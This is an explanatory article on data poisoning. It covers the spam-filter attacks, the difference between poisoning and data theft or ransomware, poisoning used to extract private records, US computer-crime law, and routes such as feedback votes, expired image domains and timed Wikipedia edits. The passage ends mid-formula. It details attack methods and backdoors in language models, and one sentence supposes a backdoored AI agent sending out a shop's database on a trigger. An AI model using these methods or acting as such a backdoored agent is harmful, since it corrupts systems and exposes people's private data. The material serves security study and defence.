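# Data poisoning of training sets: how it works, what it has been shown to do, and how it differs from data theft

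## What is data poisoning, and why does it work?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds bad examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This does not require breaking into the finished model or changing its code. Researchers began studying the attack in the 2000s on spam filters and computer-worm detectors, and have since carried it out against image classifiers, recommendation systems, speech recognisers and language models.

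A training example is one item of data that a model learns from, such as an email, a photograph or a passage of text. Usually each example comes with a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, such as "spam" or "stop sign". A classifier is a model that sorts items into a fixed set of labels. Language models need no hand-written labels for most of their training, because the next word of the text serves as the answer.

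Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels. A formula called the loss measures how poorly an answer fits its label. The loss is near zero when the two match and grows as the answer gets worse. Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. The computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

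Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the procedure as a search for the model $f$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x))$$

Here $x$ is a training example, $y$ its label and $\ell$ the loss (in practice there is also a penalty for needless complexity). The people who train a spam filter want it to classify future mail correctly, but they only have past mail, so they minimise errors on that instead. This works as long as the two are similar, but an attacker who controls some of the past mail can make them differ.

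The training loss doesn't record who supplied an example or why, so training treats false examples as evidence in the same way as true ones. With most loss functions, a false example that contradicts the rest has even more influence at first, because it produces a large loss that gradient descent then reduces. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, includes in its definition of poisoning that ordinary training, run correctly on manipulated data, ends up optimising the attacker's objective.

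### Ten bad points

A very simple spam classifier might count the suspicious phrases in each email and use that number alone to label the email "negative" (harmless) or "positive" (spam). Its training set holds 100 negatives with an average count of 2 and 100 positives with an average count of 8. The classifier sets its threshold midway between the two averages, at 5, and labels any email above that as spam. Even this classifier minimises a loss, because an average is the value with the smallest total squared distance from its points.

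Now an attacker gets ten more messages into the training set, each with a count of 20 and the label "negative". The negatives' total rises from 200 to 400 and their number from 100 to 110, so their average rises to 3.64. The midpoint between 3.64 and 8 is 5.82, so a message that scores between 5 and 5.82 used to count as spam and now passes as harmless. The poison rate, the poisoned share of all training data, is 10 examples in 210, a little under 5%.

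In general, $k$ added points of value $v$ move the threshold by

$$\frac{k(v-m)}{2(n+k)}$$

where $n$ is the number of honest negatives and $m$ their average. So the attacker can trade numbers against extremity. Ten points at 8, which look like typical spam with the wrong label, shift the threshold only to 5.27, and it takes about 38 of them to do the work of the ten at 20. A routine accuracy check could easily miss either attack. If most harmless messages score near 2 and most spam near 8, hardly any test messages fall in the gap that has changed hands, and the loss stays invisible until somebody sends spam that scores 5.5.

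### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by three goals. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the model's errors on inputs in general. If it makes a spam filter discard enough real mail, for example, people will switch the filter off. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that makes a speech recogniser mishear one particular person saying one particular digit.

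The remaining goal is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase, a pattern or an object in a picture. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them all the label he wants. Since the trigger predicts that label perfectly in the training data, the model learns a strong link between the two. Later, the attacker gives the model an input containing the trigger and gets the chosen answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

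The threshold classifier could not hold a backdoor. It has one adjustable number, and poison can only slide that number up or down. A neural network with millions of parameters can change its answer in one small region of possible inputs and leave the rest almost as it was, which is what makes targeted poisoning and backdoors feasible and also what makes average accuracy a poor test for them. (In the security profession's terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both are attacks on integrity, while indiscriminate poisoning mostly hurts availability.)

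These categories come from work on classifiers, and they fit language models less well. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a split into targeted and untargeted attacks does not cover every case when the output is text. A classifier has only a short list of possible wrong answers, whereas a text generator can give biased answers, refuse harmless requests or write insecure code, and an attacker may want any of these on one topic or on all of them.

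### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers differ in how they can change the training set. Some can only change labels, which is called label flipping. In the toy example, relabeling ten average positives as negative moves the threshold to 5.27. Some can add their own samples, as above. Others can alter existing samples. Overwriting ten average negatives with the value 20 moves the threshold to 5.9, slightly further than adding ten such samples, because it also removes ten clean examples.

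Often the attacker can't control the labels. Barreno and colleagues describe training data that people label carefully by hand, and Vassilev and colleagues describe malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software labels it. Poisoning can still work when every label is correct. Suppose the ten messages with a count of 20 really are spam and go into the training set as spam. The positives' average rises to 9.09 and the threshold to 5.55, so borderline spam gets through again. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, because each poisoned sample carries a label that a human checker would accept. Against neural networks, the attacker usually makes small changes to the samples themselves, which a computer can optimise for maximum effect.

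Poisoning also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. This is seldom realistic, but it lets researchers measure the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Cinà and colleagues found that black-box attackers usually train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison working on the real model too.

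An attacker can poison a model without knowing much about it. The attacker in the toy example needed to know which way a bad example would push the threshold, but not where the threshold was. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise specifies an attacker who knows nothing of the model's internals and only has to know what body of data its makers are likely to use. For models trained on the public web, that is easy to guess. Goldblum and colleagues note that ordinary computer security works by keeping outsiders out, whereas people who build datasets often invite outsiders to supply data.

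### Neighbouring problems

Data poisoning, in the strict sense, changes a model's parameters through its training data, so the effect remains after the attacker has gone. Several related attacks target a model that has already been trained. Evasion fools the model with a manipulated input. Prompt injection puts instructions into text that a language model reads while running, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. An attacker can also plant text in a document store that a language model consults, or in the memory that an AI agent keeps between tasks. Some researchers call this poisoning too, but the parameters don't change, so deleting the planted text restores the model's earlier behavior.

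Data can also be bad by accident, because of careless labelling or a broken sensor. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the presence of an attacker to distinguish poisoning from model collapse, the decline that occurs when generative models train on the output of earlier models. The damage can look alike from outside, but an attacker places examples where they do the most harm, so a small number can do more than the same number of random mistakes.

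### The spam filters

The early work was about email. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail (ham), and combines those frequencies into a score for each new message. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), the programmer John Graham-Cumming described two attacks on such a filter that he had presented at a 2004 MIT conference. Padding spam with random words failed, with only 0.04% of it getting through. The other attack used feedback. He sent a single user 10,000 spam messages, each with random words and a hidden image that reported back when the message was delivered. He then trained a second filter on the reports until it found a small set of words that would get spam past the first.

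People called this "Bayesian poisoning", but by present usage it was mostly evasion, a search for the filter's blind spots. Graham-Cumming himself set apart a different type of attack, in which the spammer turns innocent words into suspicious ones inside the filter's own database. He cited a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who had mixed common English words into the spam used for training and testing. Precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. (Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generates signatures of computer worms. The 2004 result seems to have a fair claim to be earlier.)

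Graham-Cumming also tested a poisoning attack of his own on a filter that retrained itself on every message. He flooded it with spams that each consisted of one nonsense word, which lowered the spam probability of all the real spam words. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 out of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, to make it throw away legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

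Their dictionary attack requires knowing only what language the victim writes in. Each attack email contains an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in the basic version. The attack works because of how the filter scores words. Suppose it has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "quarterly" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. A word's raw score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, here 0.2, which counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. If the filter then trains on 101 dictionary emails as spam, "quarterly" appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.84. The scores of words like "the", which already appear in most messages, barely change, but thousands of less common words that used to help a legitimate message through the filter now count against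 it.

Adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from it. The most damaging practical version of the attack replaced the dictionary with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. At the same 1% rate, it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

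The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails are enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack added about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar fragments) as the whole original dataset contained. At 1% it added about half that, which still means the attacker wrote roughly three quarters of all the text in the training set. The number of messages drives the scores, because SpamBayes counts the emails in which a word occurs, but anyone who looked at message sizes would have noticed the attack.

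A second attack, called the focused attack, was smaller and harder to spot. The spammer wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so he fills his messages with words he expects it to contain. Against an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack emails changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails, even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. The test covered only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

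## How does poisoning differ from stealing data or holding it to ransom?

Information security protects three properties of data. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data stays correct and nobody changes it without permission. Availability means that people can use the data, and the systems that depend on it, when they need to.

Exfiltration, which is copying data out of a system without permission, breaks confidentiality. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. It mainly breaks availability, although many gangs now copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which also breaks confidentiality. Poisoning breaks integrity, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* lists it as an integrity attack, along with attacks on the finished model and tampering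 with its answers.

A hypothetical online shop sells household appliances from many manufacturers. Its database holds two million customer reviews, along with the reviewers' names, email addresses and orders. Every month the shop trains a classifier on the reviews, using the star ratings as labels, to sort incoming messages into praise and complaints. Staff investigate any product that receives too many complaints. An attacker could copy this database, encrypt it, or post false reviews that end up in it.

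| | Copying the database | Encrypting it | Seeding it with false reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property it breaks first | Confidentiality | Availability | Integrity |
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to read, usually through a break-in or a stolen password | Permission to overwrite files, usually through a break-in | A customer account |
| What the shop notices | Often nothing until the data turns up elsewhere | Locked files and a ransom note | Possibly nothing, if only a few products are affected |
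| What the attacker gains | Data to sell, use or threaten to publish | A ransom | Wrong answers that suit him |
| Does encrypting the data help? | Yes, if the thief lacks the key | No | No |
| Does access control help? | Yes | Yes | A little, but customers must be able to post |
| Does a backup restore things? | No, the copy is still out | Yes, if the gang did not reach the backup | Only if it predates the poison, and the shop must also retrain |
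| Who suffers | Customers whose details leak | The shop and anyone waiting for an order | Buyers, and competing manufacturers |

The biggest practical difference is access. A thief or a ransomware gang has to get into the shop's systems, whereas a poisoner can use the review form that the shop built for its customers. Some poisoning does need a break-in or an insider, for example when a company writes all its training data itself. But wherever the public supplies the data, the usual protections do little. If the shop encrypts its database, it encrypts the false reviews along with the true ones. A cryptographic checksum, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, can prove that a review hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that it was honest. If the shop accepts reviews only from people who have bought the product, the attacker has to buy kettles to post false ones.

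The attacks also differ in how much they depend on secrecy. A ransomware gang has to tell the shop about the attack to collect the ransom. A thief would prefer to go unnoticed, but he keeps the data even if the shop finds out. A poisoner usually needs the secret to last, because the shop can delete the poisoned reviews and train a new classifier as soon as it finds them. Indiscriminate poisoning is harder to hide. Vassilev and colleagues note that it makes the model so much worse that routine performance measures usually expose it.

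Suppose the false reviews arrive in March, the shop discovers them in September, and it keeps backups for 90 days. Every backup contains the false reviews. An older copy would be clean, but restoring it would discard six months of honest reviews, and the classifier would keep what it had learned from the false ones until the shop retrained it. The shop itself may have lost nothing, but the attack harmed customers who bought a kettle that overheats because the classifier had filed the complaints about it under praise.

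This is a breach of integrity only in a slightly loose sense. If integrity just means that nobody changes data without permission, a false review posted through the public form doesn't breach it, because the shop permits customers to post. Clean-label poisoning fits the word even less well, since every review may be accurate and only the selection misleads. The word applies more easily to the model, which has lost its integrity because it no longer does what the shop built it to do.

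### Two uses of the same words

Machine-learning researchers also use the words "integrity" and "availability" in a way that can confuse people used to ordinary computer security. The usage goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. In the paper's scheme, an integrity attack makes the system label intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless.

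Both names describe the model's errors, not what the attacker did to the data. If an attacker floods the shop with randomly rated reviews until the classifier does no better than chance, the attacker has corrupted the data, but this counts as an "availability attack", even though the database stays online and the classifier answers as quickly as before.

Vassilev and colleagues follow the same approach in their taxonomy for the US standards institute, NIST. They define an availability breakdown as interference with other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Indiscriminate poisoning fits this definition only because it includes the word "reliable". An integrity violation, such as targeted poisoning or a backdoor, makes the system work against its intended purpose and give the answers the attacker wants. They mostly call confidentiality "privacy", which covers leaks of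 the training data and of the model itself. For generative AI, they add a fourth category, misuse, for attacks that get past the restrictions set by a model's owner.

The two schemes classify some attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues treated the number of inputs an attacker targets as a separate question, so their 2006 scheme includes targeted availability attacks, which make a system unusable for one person or service. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocked one particular legitimate email, is an example. It can't be an integrity attack in their scheme because it produces a false alarm rather than a missed intrusion. Under the NIST definitions, it is an integrity violation because it produces a wrong answer on a chosen input.

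In a paper on poisoning, either word may refer to the data or to the model's mistakes. The NIST index also lists backdoor poisoning of generative AI under both integrity and privacy, which implies that poisoning can damage more than integrity.

### Poisoning that leaks other people's data

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) found in *Truth Serum* that someone who can only add data to a training set can use that access to read what others have put there. They took the idea from cryptography, where an attacker who can alter an encrypted message in transit can sometimes use the recipient's reaction to decrypt it.

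Their simplest target is membership inference, finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained on data from a cancer drug trial, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attacker already has the record, adds his poison once, and can afterwards only query the finished model.

The attack works perfectly on one simple kind of classifier, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text by a majority vote among the most similar training examples, say the closest five. Suppose the shop also trains on private messages, and a manufacturer has the text of a warning about a kettle and wants to know whether one of its engineers sent it to the shop. The manufacturer submits four copies of the warning, two rated as complaints and two as praise, and a fifth version with a tiny change, rated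 as praise. Later it gives the classifier the original text.

The manufacturer can tell from the label whether the engineer sent the warning. If the engineer did, the five closest examples are the four copies and the engineer's message, and "complaint" wins by three votes to two. If not, the slightly changed version is the fifth example, and "praise" wins by three votes to two.

Adding correctly labelled copies of the warning to the training set wouldn't help the attacker, because the classifier would then call it a complaint whether or not the engineer had sent one. The attacker wants the possible labels to be so evenly matched that one real record decides the answer. Neural networks can't be balanced that exactly, but Tramèr and colleagues got a similar effect by adding copies of the target record with a wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training set, it contradicts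 those copies and strongly influences the model.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of the pictures, and tried to work out which of 250 target pictures each model had been trained on. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, an existing method identified 7% of the targets in a model's training set without poisoning, and 59% when the set also contained eight mislabelled copies of each target.

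One target was a picture of a ship. Without poison, models gave the correct label more than 99.9% confidence whether or not they had trained on the picture, so nobody could tell which ones had. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training set, models that had never seen the original gave "ship" at most 2.4% confidence, while those that had seen it gave as much as 28.5%. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that a model had trained on the original picture.

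Eight copies are 0.03% of 25,000 training images, but that figure holds only for an attacker with a single target. Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 target pictures at once to save time, which makes 2,000 poisoned images, or about 7% of the total. With the largest number of copies, the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The researchers got similar results with 50 targets, so the attacks don't seem to depend on one another.

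Poisoning increased the risk most for the pictures that had been safest. Among the 5% that were hardest to recognise with the existing method, adding four mislabelled copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%. Earlier work had suggested that mainly unusual records were at risk, but a poisoner can make an ordinary record unusual.

The attack can also recover content. Tramèr and colleagues placed a random six-digit number after a passage in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on that text. The attacker knew the passage but not the number. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also chose the passage and added 64 copies of it, followed by wrong digits. Finding half of the secret numbers then took up to 230 guesses each, compared with 9,018 without poison and about half a million by blind guessing. The poison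 made up 0.3% of the dataset. The improvement was considerably smaller when the attacker could not choose the passage, and attackers can rarely choose the text that comes before somebody else's secret.

Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Hospitals can use secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic protocols, to train a model together without showing one another their records. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two parties who each supplied half of the training images. One party, the attacker, followed the protocol exactly but gave all of its images the same label. To recognise half of the other party's images, it then had to accept a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 24% without the mislabelling.

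### Secrets that the attacker has never seen

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secrets such as social security numbers in larger language models. The attacker knows what the records look like, for instance that a name comes before a nine-digit number, but has never seen the number itself. He adds records with the same wording and random numbers, built so that training makes the model worse at predicting those numbers. This raises the loss for all the numbers near the real one, while the victim's own training lowers the loss for the real one. The real number then has a lower loss than the numbers around it, and it is the most likely continuation when somebody gives the model the start of the record.

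What counts is the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{loss on the real number}}{\text{average loss on similar numbers}}$$

In successful attacks $r$ was mostly between 0.01 and 0.06.

An attacker who controls the training procedure can set it to raise the loss on his decoys, but one who only supplies data can't, because training always lowers the loss on the examples it gets. Al Mamun and colleagues worked around this by putting a computed string of tokens in front of each decoy. Lowering the loss on the whole example then moves the parameters in roughly the direction that raises the loss on the decoy alone. Computing the string requires a model of the same design as the victim's.

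In a test of the data-only attack on a small GPT-2 model, 100 poisoned samples raised the probability of the real number from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty samples raised it only to 0.09. Using 500 or more also worked less well than using 100, because the extra samples raised the surrounding loss so far that the ratio left the useful range. This is unusual for poisoning, where adding more poisoned samples normally makes the attack more effective.

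Al Mamun and colleagues then attacked 100 secrets at a time, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a secret as at least weakly exposed if the model gave it a probability above 10%, which gives an attacker who asks ten times about a 65% chance of seeing it. Without poison, at most 15% of the secrets met that standard. For the data-only attack, they report 86% success in one place and up to 100% in another. The models did about as well as before on general reasoning tests. However, the secrets were invented, and the training went over the same data 20 times, which makes memorising easier. The poison was also a sizeable share of the data. In the version with images and text, 100 samples for each of 100 secrets made up 10,000 of about 210,000 examples, or nearly 5%.

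The two teams seem to disagree about differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model, usually by capping its influence and adding random noise. Tramèr and colleagues say that it provably protects a person's data even in a poisoned dataset. Al Mamun and colleagues found that it stopped their models from producing the secrets, but they could still identify the right number by measuring the loss on many candidates and looking for the one whose neighbours all scored worse.

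I think both results can be true. The differential privacy proof covers every way of questioning a model, but the strength of its guarantee depends on a setting called the privacy budget. If the attack works on a correctly trained model, the budget must have been too loose to rule it out. Al Mamun and colleagues report that adding enough noise to stop the attack made the models much less useful.

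*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a setting closer to the shop's, in which a company adapts an existing language model with examples from many contributors. Ordinary fine-tuning leaked some training data, and a contributor who controlled about 2% of the examples could extract more, on every measure and with every combination of model and dataset tested.

An attacker can also prepare the theft before the victim has collected any data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "privacy backdoors", which an attacker hides in a pretrained model before offering it to others. If the shop downloads the model and trains it further on private messages, the attacker can later query it to find out whether particular messages were in the training data. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the attacker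 changes the parameters directly. A backdoored AI agent with access to the shop's files could go further and send out the database when the trigger appears.

### Means, effects and motives

These cases are hard to classify because the three terms describe different things. "Poisoning" describes a means, corrupting what a model learns from. "Exfiltration" describes an effect, the removal of data from a system by any method. "Ransomware" combines a means with a motive. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are categories of effect, so exfiltration always belongs under confidentiality, while poisoning damages integrity first and can then damage either of the others.

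Motive is the least useful way to tell these attacks apart. The same false reviews could come from a manufacturer who wants to sell more kettles or from an extortionist who offers to point them out for a fee. The shop needs to know the means of the attack to find the damage, and its effect to decide whom to warn. If poisoned reviews have made the classifier leak private messages, the shop has a data breach to deal with even though nobody broke into the database.

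### Is it a crime to post false text?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also separates theft from damage. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines two of its clauses. The access clause covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. The transmission clause covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. That definition does not include confidentiality, so copying the shop's database falls under the access clause.

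Whether a poisoner breaks the access clause depends on what counts as authorisation. US appeals courts used to disagree about whether people exceed their authorised access by using a system for an improper purpose, such as one its terms of service forbid. Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing before the Supreme Court ruled, expected it to choose the narrower reading, under which a poisoner who bypasses no technical barrier probably does not break the clause. The Court did so in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes the resulting test as whether a technological gate keeps the person out.

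Other courts have ruled similarly. The law firm Proskauer reports that one federal appeals court found that the concept of access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered researchers who planned to give false information to employment websites to test them for discrimination. It held that merely breaking a site's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. Someone who posts false reviews on an open site is in much the same position, although the researchers had better motives.

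A poisoner who gets past a technical check is in a weaker legal position. Kilovaty argues that prompt injection can be unauthorised access when it bypasses restrictions written in code, and the same reasoning might apply to someone who defeats the shop's check that reviewers have bought the product. But Kilovaty also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and it isn't clear which a purchase check would be.

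The transmission clause is the greater risk because it doesn't require unauthorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues conclude that poisoning a model through its feedback channel very likely counts as damage and would on its face violate this clause. On that view, it is no defence that the shop lets everyone post, because it permits people to write reviews, not to damage its classifier. But they argue from the wording of the Act and cite no court decision about a poisoned model.

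A prosecutor would still have to prove that the poisoner intended the damage. A manufacturer who posts false praise to impress shoppers may not know that the shop trains a classifier on it. The Act has a separate provision for reckless damage, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that it applies only to people who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Somebody who used the public form carelessly would therefore probably not be guilty under either provision.

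The law is even less clear when an attacker puts false text on his own website and the shop's software collects it. The attacker has sent nothing to the shop directly. A recent ruling on AI shopping tools, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, depended on the related question of who accesses a website when an AI agent helps a user navigate it. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the court decided it was the user, and that which computer contacts the other may matter in such cases. The ruling did not concern poisoning, but a defendant could point out that the shop's computer contacted his.

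Calo and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, had already warned that the gap between the Act and technical practice was growing, now that hacking may include tricking a model. Calo told Quartz, for *A legal question for the AI age*, that every attempt to classify such attacks ended in "on the one hand, on the other hand". The shop may have other remedies, such as the state-law claims for breach of contract and interference with business that Siva Kumar and colleagues mention.

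Siva Kumar and colleagues think that membership inference by ordinary queries breaks neither clause on the narrow reading, because the attacker bypasses no barrier and damages nothing. If they are right, someone who poisons the shop's classifier to learn what is in its private messages, using an attack like the one in *Truth Serum*, may commit a crime by posting the reviews but not by querying the classifier afterward.

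## How do corrupted samples get into a training set?

An attacker can send bad data directly to the people who train a model, or leave it where they are likely to collect it. Goldblum and colleagues call the first method "active" manipulation and the second "passive" manipulation. An attacker who sends data knows it has arrived, but not whether anyone will train on it. An attacker who leaves data on the web may reach many developers at once, but only if crawlers (programs that copy web pages) collect it and the developers' filters don't remove it.

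### Votes from users

Chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and some developers use them in post-training, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. An ordinary user controls his prompts and votes, but the model generates the answers, so he can't simply write the training example he wants.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack that gets around this. The attacker words prompts so that the model gives the false answer about half the time, and votes for that answer whenever it appears. If the model already gave it every time, the votes would change its behavior little. The simulation mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used both to train a model with seven billion parameters. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked a false financial headline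 over a true one in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 poisoned votes in a set of 2,000, it reverted to its old answers about financial news and an invented animal. Even with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of answers to open coding tasks after 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already has is easier than adding a new fact.

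The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial chatbots, and some developers don't train directly on votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, explains that votes made a poor training target because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. The chatbot's developers use predicted votes only as one extra score for ranking candidate answers. They made this change with honest users in mind, but it also reduces the influence of an attacker's votes. Detecting those votes is harder because honest users sometimes cast similar ones. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real user praising a chatbot for answers that broke its own safety rules.

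Users have more control in federated learning, where phones or other devices train on their owners' data and send only parameter changes to a central server. An attacker controls the examples and labels on his own device and the changes it sends, though it is one of many devices. Goldblum and colleagues point out that secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides each user's changes from the server, also stops the server from checking them for tampering.

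### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are just lists of web addresses with a caption or a name for each picture, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was made.

Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anybody can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. The attacker has to control a domain on the dataset's list of image addresses, and can't add entries to the list or change captions.

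The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer datasets. The table gives the share of each dataset that was on expired domains and the minimum share an attacker could have taken over for $1,000.

| Dataset | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Checksums for the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF (2023) | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |
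| Falcon RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| OBELISC (2023) | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a looser check that an attacker can fool |
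| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes, but most download programs ignored them |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, but most download programs ignored them |

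For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of it were already for sale for under $1,000, because they had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the original datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC-3M alone had at least 29 such downloads a month.

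They also tested whether the attack works when the captions stay fixed. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they chose captions that suited the attack and replaced the matching pictures, limiting themselves to pictures hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000. They then trained an image model on the altered copy. They tried to make the model mistake ten unrelated pictures for particular objects, and succeeded with six. They also tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as explicit, and succeeded with nine. They replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but all 20 targets shared one training run, so the total was about 0.005%.

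After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish a checksum for every picture, so that a download program can reject any file that has changed. The researchers added this check to the program that had sent about three quarters of the requests they logged. Users can leave the check off, and many have a reason to, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its checksum. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly. A strict check would throw away the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

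The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that it revealed no new weakness, since the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Even the three newest datasets in the table, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no checksums. Official US guidance now names expired domains as a risk to training data, according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

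### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism quickly, often within minutes. An attacker who wants to poison a model this way needs his edit to be on the page when it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers train on. The timing of these copies used to be easy to predict. In 2022 Wikipedia made a snapshot of the English edition twice a month, on known dates, and copied the articles in a fixed order over about a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within half an hour when a given article would be copied. In what they call frontrunning, an attacker changes the article shortly before then, and the false text stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

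The edit fails if the attacker makes it after the copy, or so early that an editor has time to undo it. The share of articles he can poison is therefore

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

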